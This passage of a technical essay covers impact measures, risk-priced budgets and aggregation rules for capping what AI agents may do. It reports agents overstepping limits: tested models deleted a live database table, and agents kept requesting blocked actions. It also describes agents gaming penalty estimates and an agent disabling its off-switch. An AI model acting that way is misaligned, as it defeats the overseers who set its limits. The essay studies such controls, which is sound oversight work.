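| Baseline | What the agent did wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | Took sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Rescued a vase from the belt for a reward, then put it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither |

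Relative reachability avoided both errors when used with the last of these baselines, stepwise inaction. It also kept the agent from getting a box permanently stuck in a corner. The simpler penalty failed the box test with every baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and checks how much each action alters its ability to achieve them:

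penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing. The bars make gains count as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so for free.

The extra goals needn't resemble what people want. The experiments used random goals, and five were enough for good behaviour in one of the grids. Of seven agents tested on five grids, only the full method had the best outcome on all five. Relative reachability failed on two, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both if it used the full method's baseline and treatment of gains. The experiments therefore support those two design choices more than they support counting goals rather than states.

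### An allowance of small impacts

A penalty of 0.25 means little to someone who has to set a cap. In 2018 Turner had suggested a unit in the post *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The designer picks a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and calls its penalty one unit. An agent with an allowance of N units then maximises

u − Σ penalty(aₖ) / (N × unit),

where u scores how well it does its task, from 0 to 1. Doing nothing carries no penalty. A plan that uses more than N units loses more than 1 point and can gain at most 1, so the agent always does better by staying idle. This is a quota on impact with an explicit unit, though the agent enforces it on itself.

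One of Turner's examples has four goals of equal weight: the floor is painted, the floor is unpainted, the agent is in a closet, or the agent is outside. The reference action has a penalty of 0.5 and N is 1, so the allowance is 0.5. Painting the floor rules out one goal, so its penalty is 0.25. This is half the allowance, so an agent that wants the floor painted scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Walking into the closet through a one-way door rules out two goals, which would use the whole allowance and gain nothing, for a score of −1. The agent therefore paints the floor and stops.

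Turner and colleagues prove that if the designer divides an action's penalty by that of a mild reference action, multiplying the extra rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the result. Subtracting one value from the other removes the constant, and the division removes the multiplier. On Stevens's account, an impact of "20 reference actions" is therefore a real quantity, unlike a risk level of 1, 2 or 3. A shop could use one correct 50-euro refund as its reference action.

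However, the penalty for a script isn't always the sum of the penalties for its actions. Suppose an agent moves 500 euros out of an account and then moves them back. If the transfers count as two actions, each has a penalty because it changes what the agent could do next. If they count as one script, they cancel out and the penalty is zero. In general |x + y| is never more than |x| + |y|, so bundling can reduce the number of units counted but never increase it. The 40 refunds would be less of a problem because they all reduce the shop's cash. A comment under the 2018 post acknowledges that smaller steps could increase the penalty, and tentatively offers a reformulation to prevent this.

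One reader doubted that such an agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy nearly all of Turner's requirements for a good impact measure.

Impact measures have been hard to scale in practice. Krakovna and colleagues compared every pair of states, which is impossible outside toy worlds. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) still considered impact measures unusable for advanced agents, because nobody can observe the full state of an open-ended environment. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) have since adapted Turner's penalty to language-model agents by replacing the calculated values with scores from other evaluators and adjusting the penalty's weight as errors occur.

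Osogami would limit the number of consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement. If sequences of T − 1 actions are known to have very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T. The argument depends on each action being harmless and easy to identify. That is a reasonable assumption for a robot that can only move one step at a time, but not for an agent that can write scripts.

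### A charge for possible loss

Chen's insurance scheme for agents avoids abstract goals and measures impact in money. Before each action with outside consequences, the software calculates a toll:

toll(a) = ρ(loss if the agent does *a*) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default).

Here ρ turns a range of possible losses into one number. The safe default is the least committing action that serves the same purpose, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for approval instead of making it. The contract specifies this default in advance, so nobody can choose a convenient comparison after seeing the toll. If the toll is negative, the charge is zero.

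Chen mainly uses a version of ρ called entropic risk:

ρ(L) = (1/γ) · ln E[exp(γL)],

where L is the loss, E marks an expected value, and a larger γ gives more weight to large losses. Suppose each 50-euro refund has a 2 per cent chance of going to someone who wasn't owed it, in which case the shop loses the money. Take γ = 0.02 per euro, and for now let the safe default, a draft for approval, cost nothing. The toll for one refund is

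50 × ln(0.98 + 0.02 × e¹) ≈ 1.69 euros,

somewhat more than the expected loss of 1 euro.

The total harm from several refunds depends on whether the mistakes are connected. If they are independent, the harm from each one adds up. If the only danger is that the whole list is out of date, either every refund is wrong or none is. The table shows the total harm if nobody notices the mistakes until the end of the day.

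| Refunds sent | Expected loss | Toll, independent mistakes | Toll, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €1.69 | €1.69 |
| 2 | €2 | €3.38 | €6.01 |
| 4 | €4 | €6.76 | €36.42 |
| 5 | €5 | €8.45 | €68.66 |
| 40 | €40 | €67.58 | €1,804.40 |

The gate estimates an upper bound on the impact of each proposed action. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the gate deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise, it blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default, or asks a person.

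With a budget of 60 euros and exact estimates, the gate would let through 35 refunds if mistakes were independent. If mistakes shared a cause, it would let through only four, because the fifth would cost 32.24 euros and only 23.58 euros would remain. The rest would become drafts. A script containing all 40 refunds would exceed the budget in either case, so the gate would stop it before the first payment. The agent therefore gains nothing by bundling refunds here, and Chen also proves that splitting doesn't lower the total toll within a suitable aggregation boundary.

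Chen guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true tolls of all the executed actions add up to no more than the starting budget. The gate never deducts more than the remaining budget, so the estimated tolls can't exceed the starting budget in total. If every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the true tolls can't exceed it either. The guarantee therefore depends on Chen's assumption that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are high enough at once.

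A shop would break this assumption if it wrongly treated the mistakes as independent. The gate would then deduct about 59 euros for 35 refunds that actually cost 1,554 euros.

The guarantee also applies only to tolls and does not limit losses. In the shared-mistake case, the four refunds cost 36.42 euros in tolls, but the shop still has a 2 per cent chance of losing 200 euros. Chen does not claim that the gate makes an agent behave better overall, since an agent with no safer way to do its job may stop.

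Irreversibility raises an action's toll, so it doesn't need a separate score. Chen proves that an action's toll is above zero if the action could cause a loss that later steps can't repair and ρ registers that loss. Permitting a new action increases the worst risk the contract allows only if that action is riskier than everything already permitted.

### Experiments with the gate

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes working software that sorts an agent's actions into seven classes by the type of tool and its inputs. Reading, adding records and small payments carry no charge. The software estimates a price for each of the other actions and sets that amount aside as a reserve.

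A simulated customer-service desk with five scenarios is the closest match to the shop. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's actions that the gate let through, weighted by their impact. The losses include a penalty for turning away customers with a valid claim, since otherwise blocking everything would look ideal.

| Limit | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
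| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action, no budget | 75% | $287 |

A budget of 700 released about as much authority as the fixed cap did, with half the loss. The result is encouraging, but Chen invented both the scenarios and the losses.

Another test replayed 360 recorded runs in which agents worked on databases. Raising the budget by 4 per cent, from 6,250 units to 6,500, increased the average loss from $227 to $947, because the gate could then let an agent delete a whole table, and did so in 53 per cent of runs. An operator using this kind of gate should check which single action a slightly larger budget would allow, and set a separate limit on the most harmful actions.

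Budgets don't transfer between jobs either. Releasing half the authority took 289 units at the service desk, 576 and 1,014 in replays of retail and airline conversations, and 6,457 for the databases. (Chen contradicts the last figure elsewhere by placing it above 8,000, but also reports a release of 55 per cent at that budget, which fits the lower figure.)

Chen also let three models work on a live database. With a budget of 500, none caused a loss in 30 runs. This is weak evidence for the pricing, because the harmful actions were priced far above 500 and a plain ban would have worked equally well. With a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models in all five of their runs deleted a table that looked unused but wasn't, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. After a first refusal, the models proposed another 1 to 2.4 priced actions on average, so anyone designing a gate should expect repeated requests.

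The stress tests revealed a fault like Ethereum's. When an agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool, an early version of the software counted it as an ordinary outside request, at 230 units instead of 1,000, and allowed it on a budget of 500. Chen fixed this by having the software read the command itself before deciding how many units to count.

An early version also required no reserve for ten $50 coupons, although a single $500 refund required 675. The revised version adds up the payments made to each customer and reserves 1.5 × (E − 50) when the total, E dollars, is more than 50. Ten coupons for one customer now need the same reserve as one $500 refund. But the shop's 40 refunds go to 40 different people, none of whom gets more than $50, so the reserve would still be zero. If the shop added up all its refunds for the day, the same formula would give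 1.5 × (2,000 − 50) = 2,925.

### Doubts about the estimates

Any method that compares an action with a baseline can go wrong if the baseline is bad. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats looks harmless. A fixed safe default is a better baseline than doing nothing, but it has to be cheap. If the time a person spends approving each draft costs the shop 3 euros, the toll for one independent refund is 1.69 − 3, which is negative, so the charge is zero and the agent can send any number of refunds without using its budget.

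*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another baseline, which Kosoy suggested in 2021. It is how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a human. This baseline has the advantage that a shop could observe it, by recording what its staff do with a sample of drafts and what that costs.

Delayed effects are easy to miss. In one of Turner and colleagues' grids, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the switch. When the comparison covered only one step, disabling the switch received a penalty of 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it a step later. Compared with being switched off, the penalty would have been 250. The remedy is to compare the consequences after several steps. A shop would have to decide how many weeks to wait for complaints and disputed payments, and any effect that came later would still not count.

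The choice of ρ matters a great deal when losses are rare and very large. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million euros. Its expected loss is only 1,000 euros, but with γ = 0.02 its toll is about 999,655 euros, so the gate would never allow it.

*Insuring Every Action* also requires each reserve to cover the actual loss with a stated probability. If the shop accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure across the 40 actions, it can allow 0.125 per cent for each. The million-euro loss is less likely than that, so a reserve of zero would satisfy the rule. An ordinary refund would need the full 50 euros in reserve, because a 2 per cent chance of losing it is too high. In practice the shop probably couldn't tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, so it should forbid actions that risk a million-euro loss instead of pricing them.

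An agent may also influence its own estimates. In Turner's scheme, the agent calculates its penalty from its own model of the world. One reader of the 2018 post described an agent that builds a device to set itself back one step whenever it acts. It would then be equally able to achieve its goals whether it acted or did nothing, so a plan to seize control could have no measured impact. In reply, Turner proposed rejecting steps that don't help with the task and penalising any attempt to make the reference action look bigger.

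In Chen's design, software outside the model calculates each action's impact, and the model never receives the passwords it would need to act directly. But if the agent learns which requests fit its budget, it will tend to propose actions whose impact the software has underestimated. Past records then no longer represent what the agent will do, and estimates that were high enough in testing may be too low in use. Chen recognises this and requires a method that adapts as the agent runs, but does not prove that such a method will work against an agent trying to beat it.

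None of these measures settles whose losses matter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, not other people's. An agent that wrongly refused a customer's refund could keep all its options while the customer lost the money. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, but this leaves open which humans to ask.

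Measuring impact in money has the same difficulty. If the shop counts only its own losses, leaking a customer's address costs nothing unless someone sues or stops buying. Chen's simulation includes a cost for wrongly refused refunds, but that cost is the company's lost business. A shop that wants its quota to protect customers has to add their losses to L and set an amount for each, including harms with no market price.

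## Splitting a large action into small ones

To prevent large mistakes, a shop might let its agent make payments of up to 100 euros on its own and require approval for anything larger. This threshold applies to each payment separately, so it doesn't limit the day's total. The agent could issue 4,000 refunds of 50 euros each in a day without approval.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. The agent needs approval for any purchase over $100 and may not spend more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 each in one day. Each is within the first limit, but together they cost $270 and break the second. Software that checks each purchase in isolation will find nothing wrong.

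Kurady and colleagues call this a cumulative sum violation. It can happen without bad intent, since three departments might have asked for supplies on the same day. The quantities can also be of different kinds. In another of their examples, a loan applicant's income, requested amount and debt each pass their own check, but the combined risk score is high enough to require a referral, which no part of the system makes.

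The remedy is to keep a running total. Before the third purchase the total is $180, which leaves $70, so the software should block the purchase or ask for approval. A cruder remedy is to cap the number of purchases. An agent limited to 20 purchases of at most $100 can't spend more than $2,000, although neither limit alone would guarantee that.

### How the law treats splitting

Lawmakers have long faced this problem wherever a duty applies only above a threshold. Their rules differ in what they add together and in whether the person's purpose in splitting matters.

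| Rule | What is added together | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | One person's cash paid in, or cash taken out, at all of a bank's branches in one business day | No |
| US ban on structuring | Cash transactions of any size, at any number of banks, over any period | Yes |
| US public purchasing | Everything the buyer knew it needed | Yes |
| EU public contracts | All parts of a purchase, and repeat contracts over 12 months | Not for dividing a contract, though good reasons can excuse it |
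| EU environmental assessment | Effects of projects that are close together, similar or connected | No |

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. *Aggregation*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. This applies whatever the customer's reasons. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, and counts weekend deposits toward the next business day.

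Arranging transactions to avoid the report is called structuring, and a separate law prohibits it. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, it carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, but only if the person acted "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from a council of US banking regulators, says that transactions can count as structuring even if they don't exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. It also says that if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank may need to look into it but should not assume structuring.

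In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. According to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Congress removed the requirement later that year, so intent to avoid a report is now enough.

The reporting rule doesn't require proof of purpose because triggering it only means filing a form, whereas a conviction for structuring can put someone in prison. Reaching a quota is more like triggering the reporting rule, so the shop's software can add up payments without anyone proving why the agent split them. A series of payments just under a threshold is still a good reason for a person to read the log.

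Public bodies have to follow stricter procedures for larger purchases. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* forbids US officials from breaking a requirement into smaller purchases "merely to" avoid those procedures. *FAR Overhaul*, the interim text of the regulation's ongoing rewrite, keeps the ban and the word "merely".

*Split Purchases*, a US Army rule for staff who buy with a government card, defines the requirement as the total known at the time of purchase. In its example, a cardholder receives a request for $6,000 of goods on Monday and orders them. On Wednesday the same customer asks for another $5,000 of goods from the same seller. Although the total exceeds the rule's $10,000 threshold for the simplest purchases, this is not a split, because the cardholder didn't know about the second request on Monday. (The threshold rose to $15,000 in October 2025, according to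 George Mason University's *FAROut September 15, 2025* (2025).) But if several cardholders under one supervisor buy similar items at about the same time to meet a need already known, the Army counts their purchases together.

By this test, the shop's list of 40 customers is one requirement of 2,000 euros, because the agent had the whole list before it paid anyone. If the same 40 complaints had arrived one at a time, they would be 40 requirements of 50 euros. The distinction helps to identify deliberate splitting but is less useful for limiting losses, because the shop loses 2,000 euros either way.

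The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) prohibits a public body from choosing a method of valuing a contract with the intention of escaping the directive. It also prohibits the body from dividing a purchase in a way that has the effect of escaping the directive, even unintentionally, unless it has objective reasons.

The directive also has an exception for small parts of a larger purchase. A public body can award a contract for supplies or services worth less than 80,000 euros without the full procedure, even when the whole purchase is above the threshold. Together, the parts exempted this way may not exceed 20 per cent of the whole. A shop could similarly leave refunds under 10 euros uncounted until they add up to 50 euros in a day, and count every refund after that.

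In *Commission v Germany* (2012), decided under an earlier procurement directive, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that budgeting did not justify dividing the work. The municipality of Niedernhausen had renovated a public building in phases for budgetary reasons and awarded the architects' work in separate contracts. *ECJ Decides on the Arbitrary Separation of Uniform Service Contracts* (2012) explains that the work belonged to one construction project, so the municipality should have invited bids from across the EU. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the current directive with a regulation.

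EU law also requires an environmental assessment of projects likely to have significant effects, and lets member states set thresholds for some types of project. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Irish thresholds based on size, including one for peat extraction, because many small projects could together do serious damage without anyone assessing them. The Commission did not have to prove that a developer had divided a project on purpose. In a 2008 case about Madrid's ring road, the court left a Spanish judge to decide whether several sets of roadworks should be assessed together, considering how close, similar and connected they were. An agent's software needs a definite total before the next payment, so it cannot weigh such factors over months as a judge can.

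### Charging for the rise in a running total

A running total can set the charge for each action as well as trigger a limit. Chen sets charges this way and proves that an agent then can't reduce its total charge by splitting a large action into small ones.

Let E be the running total inside one aggregation boundary, such as the euros refunded today. Choose a function Φ that is zero when the total is zero and never falls as the total grows. An action that adds x to the total then uses

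Φ(E + x) − Φ(E)

units of the quota. Suppose a series of actions takes the total from E₀ to E₁, then to E₂, and so on up to Eₙ. The charges add up to

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(Eₙ₋₁)] = Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(E₀).

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Only the first and last values remain, and they are the same however the agent divides the work.

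The table uses Φ(E) = (E/100)², so each further euro adds more to Φ than the last. The agent pays out 200 euros, starting from zero.

| Payments | Running total | Units for each payment | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 100, 100 | 100, 200 | 1, 3 | 4 |
| 150, 50 | 150, 200 | 2.25, 1.75 | 4 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 4 |

When the same formula applied to each payment in isolation, four payments of 50 euros used only 1 unit, so the number of units an isolated action used had to be proportional to its size. Chen's result doesn't contradict this, because here the number of units a payment uses also depends on what came before it.

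The proportional charge is the special case in which the history makes no difference. If a payment of x always uses the same number of units, then Φ(E + x) − Φ(E) has the same value for every E. At E = 0 that value is Φ(x), so

Φ(E + x) = Φ(E) + Φ(x).

This is the equation for an additive charge, and its only solutions here are Φ(x) = kx. An operator who wants to charge each payment without regard to earlier ones must therefore make the charge proportional to the amount. If the operator keeps a running total, any Φ that never decreases will work.

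The purchasing agent's daily limit is another special case, in which Φ is 0 for totals up to $250 and 1 above that, and any purchase with a nonzero charge needs approval. The purchase that takes the day's total past $250 therefore needs approval, whether it is the first of the day or the thirtieth.

If only refunds use units, a cap of 100 units on (E/100)² is the same as a cap of 1,000 euros on E, and the operator might as well write it that way. The shape of Φ matters only when several totals count toward the same cap. If the shop keeps a separate total for each customer, paying 2,000 euros to one customer would use 400 units, while paying 50 euros to each of 40 customers would use 40 × 0.25 = 10. That suits a shop worried about large payments to one person, but the refund script would use few units.

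### What the theorem assumes

The theorem doesn't determine what an operator should measure. If E counts tool calls, an agent can still save units by bundling its work into a script. Splitting and bundling stop saving units only if E measures something that doesn't depend on how the agent divides up its work, such as an amount in euros.

The software must also update the total before it calculates how many units the next action uses. Suppose two agents share a quota and each starts a payment of 100 euros when the total is zero. If the software calculates the units for both payments before recording either, each payment uses 1 unit, and together they use 2 units instead of 4.

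A correct check can still come too early. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must refer a customer to a manager if past losses exceed $250,000. The software checks the total when the documents show $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, but nobody repeats the check, so a customer with $285,000 of losses gets an automatic quote. They propose recalculating the total from the original documents just before the insurer commits itself. A shop should likewise check the final amount of a refund just before paying it, in case someone has added a delivery charge since the agent proposed it.

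Chen's third assumption is that the total captures everything in the agent's past actions that affects the possible loss. This is often close to true for refunds in euros. It fails when the order of actions matters, as it does for backing up and deleting a database, because either order could produce the same total. Chen acknowledges that an agent could then lower its charge by reordering its actions.

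### Sessions, helpers and accounts

The theorem applies within a single aggregation boundary. Chen defines one by the legal entity, the time window, the type of action and the currency. If work that belongs in one boundary is spread over m boundaries in equal parts, each has a total of E/m, and with the squared charge the sum is

m × (E/(100m))² = (1/m) × (E/100)².

Splitting 200 euros across four separate totals reduces the charge from 4 units to 1, just as splitting it into four isolated payments did. A proportional charge avoids this, but it offers little protection if each total has its own cap. For example, an agent can spend 1,000 euros across four sessions capped at 250 euros each.

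Chen says that new sessions, helper agents and relabelled actions must not reset the count, and that simple boundary designs don't ensure this by default. The operator has to join the totals. For sessions and helpers, the easiest way is to keep one total outside all the agents, in software that every payment must pass through.

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), a ruling from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, covers a similar case involving people. A customer gives $7,000 in cash to each of two representatives of the same money-transfer company on the same day. Neither representative knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both. FinCEN ruled that the company must add the payments together and report $14,000 in cash, whether the money went to one recipient or two. Two AI agents that share a quota may also lack information about each other's work,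 so something that can track both has to keep the count.

When agents share a total and each additional euro uses more units, the order in which they act also matters. If one agent refunds 100 euros and another then refunds 100 more, the first uses 1 unit and the second uses 3 for the same amount of work. The sum is right, but a manager shouldn't compare the two agents by the units each used.

Accounts are harder to combine because someone has to decide which ones belong together. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set the presumption aside if, for example, the companies share staff and an address or repeatedly pay each other's expenses. In one example, two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same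 day, and the bank should report the combined $11,000.

The bank must also add up what one person does for different people. If an employee deposits $5,000 in a personal account and $6,000 in an employer's account on the same day, and the bank knows this, it has to report the total. A shop may need two totals, one for what its agent pays out and one for what each customer receives. For the second, the shop has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same customer. Kurady and colleagues note that keeping better records of the agent's actions won't help if the system adds them up under the wrong identities.

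### Choosing the time window

A quota that resets at midnight lets an agent with a limit of 250 euros a day pay out 250 just before midnight and 250 just after. A rolling window prevents this by adding up the payments from the previous 24 hours each time the agent pays, so that the total for any 24-hour period cannot exceed 250 euros.

Even a rolling window allows 7,500 euros in a 30-day month. It also weakens a rising charge over longer periods, because old payments drop out of the total. With the squared charge, paying 200 euros in one day uses 4 units, but paying 50 euros a day for four days uses 1.

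Regulators choose different windows for similar sums. The $10,000 rule for banks covers one business day. A rule FinCEN adopted in 2001 for cash paid to ordinary businesses adds later payments to the first for a year. A shop could base its window on how long its staff would take to notice a problem. If someone reviews the refunds every Friday, a daily limit alone allows up to a week of mistakes, so the shop also needs a weekly limit.

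### Boundaries drawn too wide

Putting everything in one total adds up unrelated work, even though it looks like the safest option. Suppose a support agent and a purchasing agent share a quota of 2,000 euros a day. After the purchasing agent has spent 1,900 euros on packaging, the support agent can make only two refunds of 50 euros, and a third customer has to wait for a manager. With the squared charge, those two refunds would use 20² − 19² = 39 units, compared with 1 unit if they had been the first payments of the day.

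Frequent stops of this kind may also teach managers to approve requests without reading them. The law allows separate totals for similar reasons. The European Union lets a unit of a public body value its purchases separately if it is independently responsible for them, and FinCEN tells banks not to combine the totals of companies they have found to be independent.

Separate totals for refunds and supplies would solve the shop's problem, but only if the agent labels each payment correctly. If it recorded a refund as a purchase from the customer, the payment would count toward the supplies limit. The shop can reduce the effect of such errors by adding a combined cap, for instance 1,000 euros a day for refunds, 1,000 for supplies and 1,500 for both together. A mislabelled refund would then still count toward the 1,500 euros.

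## Writing and testing a counting rule

A shop that wants a counting rule for its refund agent has to settle the purpose, the unit, the place of the counter, the events that count, the aggregation boundary, the treatment of failures, the number, and what happens when the agent reaches it. It should take them in that order, because each choice narrows the next. (The shop's figures below are illustrations.)

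### From the purpose to the list of events

The owner worries that the agent might get stuck and repeat itself all night, or that it might pay out too much money or change too many records before anyone notices. Tool calls are a reasonable unit for catching the first problem. The second requires counting both euros and changed records, because a script can overwrite 5,000 addresses without paying a single refund. The owner should write both worries into the rule so that whoever later decides a doubtful case knows what the count is for.

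Each counter should be placed where it will catch every event it is meant to count. The software around the model can count tool calls as the model produces them, the database's change log can supply the number of changes made under the agent's own account, and the function that sends payments can add up the euros sent. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes building the software around a model and manually testing ten other products. Joshi lists a fault in which one path through the agent's loop skips the step counter, so the agent never reaches its limit. The remedy is to replace the model with a fixed series of replies and check that the counter rises on every path.

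The software has to check the quota before the agent acts. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk $250,000, where a price alert made many of them buy at once. When the software halted the agents only after observed losses reached the limit, final losses were 1.03 times the limit if losses were reported instantly and 2.2 times if reports were delayed. When the software set money aside before each purchase, none of 300 runs exceeded the limit.

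The shop next lists the events that count and those that are free. Requests for approval and hand-overs to staff belong on the free list. No list will be complete, so the shop also needs a rule for unrecognised actions. Mohammadi's design counts such an action as whichever class uses the most quota among those it might belong to, while a shop with few tools can hold it for approval. The shop then sets the aggregation boundary, which here covers all sessions, helper agents and scripts over a rolling 24 hours.

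### Reserving units before the outcome is known

With retries, one request to the model in Joshi's software can involve 18 attempts, three in each of six rounds. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for running agents under fixed permissions and budgets, counts all such attempts as one call, and Zhang warns that the count therefore doesn't match the provider's bill. For refunds, a request number lets the software match each retry to the original request.

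That leaves the refund that times out, when nobody knows whether the customer has the money. Zhang's answer is reservation and settlement:

1. Before sending a request, the software sets aside the most it could use.
2. When the result is known, the software replaces the reservation with the actual amount.
3. If the request certainly never started, the software releases the reservation.
4. If the request may have started and nobody can measure what it did, the software charges the full reservation.

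A missing reply, a timeout or a crash never proves that nothing happened. In one of Joshi's tests, a command with a three-second time limit kept running after the software reported a timeout, and finished its work. In another, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command three times. The command completed every time, although the software recorded "aborted before completion".

Suppose the shop has a cap of 1,000 euros and the agent has already refunded 900.

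| Event | Settled | Reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| The agent requests refund A, for 50 euros | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Refund A times out | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| The agent requests refund B, for 50 euros | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| The software finds that B never left the shop | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| The payment service confirms A | 950 | 0 | 50 |

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how workers can overspend a budget if a timeout returns a worker's share to the pool. Two workers each hold one unit, which allows one payment. The second worker pays. The first sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the controller assumes that the worker has died and returns its unit to the pool. The second worker spends that unit too, and then the first payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget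 for two, although every step looked reasonable.

Some designs are less strict. In *Pollard* (2026), a failed call releases its reservation, and reservations can expire so that a worker that disappears doesn't hold units forever. If the worker finishes after all, the software reports its work separately, outside the guarantee. This is acceptable for lookups, but for payments the shop should keep counting the call against the quota until the payment service confirms what happened.

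Cautious reservations can overstate spending. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), 215 of 221 requests had a confirmed cost, and known charges came to $0.121. The other six, about 3 per cent of requests, kept their full reservations, which made up two-thirds of the $0.363 upper bound. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, found that a simple estimate of model costs reserved four to six times what calls used. Refunds largely avoid this problem because the amount is known before payment. When a script issues refunds, the payment function should reserve the amount of each one as the script requests it.

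The counter also has to check the total and reserve from it in one step, because agents may share a quota. When Khan tested several agents sharing a budget, spending passed the cap in all 30 runs with a counter that several agents could update at once, and in none with a counter that only one agent could update at a time.

### Choosing the number and the stop

The limit has to be high enough to allow ordinary work and low enough that the owner could bear the losses incurred before someone notices a problem. On its busiest normal day in three months, the shop's agent made 71 tool calls, changed 58 records and refunded 640 euros. The owner could bear to lose, say, 1,000 euros. If ordinary refunds had exceeded that amount, no limit would have worked, and the shop would have needed faster reviews or an agent with fewer permissions.

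A cap between the two should let routine work through and stop most of a surge. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's limit allowed all the routine purchases before the price alert and 14 per cent of the surge after it.

When an agent reaches a cap, the software should refuse the next action before it starts and tell the agent and the staff which cap applied. Joshi recommends recording exactly one reason why each job ended, because otherwise a job that hit its cap can look like one that finished. A manager who then approves more work shouldn't raise the cap to allow it. Mohammadi puts the extra work in a separate account, which keeps the ordinary budget unchanged and records who accepted the additional risk.

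### The agreement test

Before using a draft rule, the shop can have two people mark the actions in the same log. Researchers who study texts and conversations call this unitizing and measure how well people agree on where units begin and end. Suppose Mia and Tom mark a 20-line log using a draft that says only that "each action affecting a customer" counts as one.

| Lines | What happened | Mia's actions | Tom's actions |
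|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | A refund timed out (4–5) and succeeded on retry (6–7) | 4–7 | 4–5 and 6–7 |
| 9–10 | An email to the same customer | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| 13–18 | A refund (13–16) and an email (17–18) to another customer | 13–16 and 17–18 | 13–18 |

Both count four actions, but they agree on only one. Harold Guetzkow's coefficient from 1950 would miss this, because it compares only how many units each person found. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, objects that it leaves open what people actually counted, and offers a coefficient that compares the positions of the units:

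α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the units had landed at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If nobody sorts the units into kinds, the calculation is short.

- For each pair of overlapping units, count the lines that belong to only one of them. Mia's and Tom's five pairs have 2, 2, 0, 2 and 4 such lines, so the average is Dₒ = 10/5 = 2. (A unit that overlaps nothing would add twice its own length and count as one more pair.)
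- Take the lengths of all the units, which are 4, 2, 4 and 2 for Mia and 2, 2, 2 and 6 for Tom. Divide the sum of their squares by their sum: Dₑ = 88/24 ≈ 3.67.

The result is α = 1 − 2/3.67 ≈ 0.45. Researchers often want at least 0.80 and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, according to *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists*. The draft rule fails because it falls below even that minimum. Based on the disputed lines, the revised rule counts a refund and its retries as one action and always counts an email as a separate action.

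A rule that counts one type of log entry avoids most arguments about boundaries, since each person only has to say yes or no to each entry. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a simple formula for two people:

α = 1 − (n − 1) · m/(n₀ · n₁),

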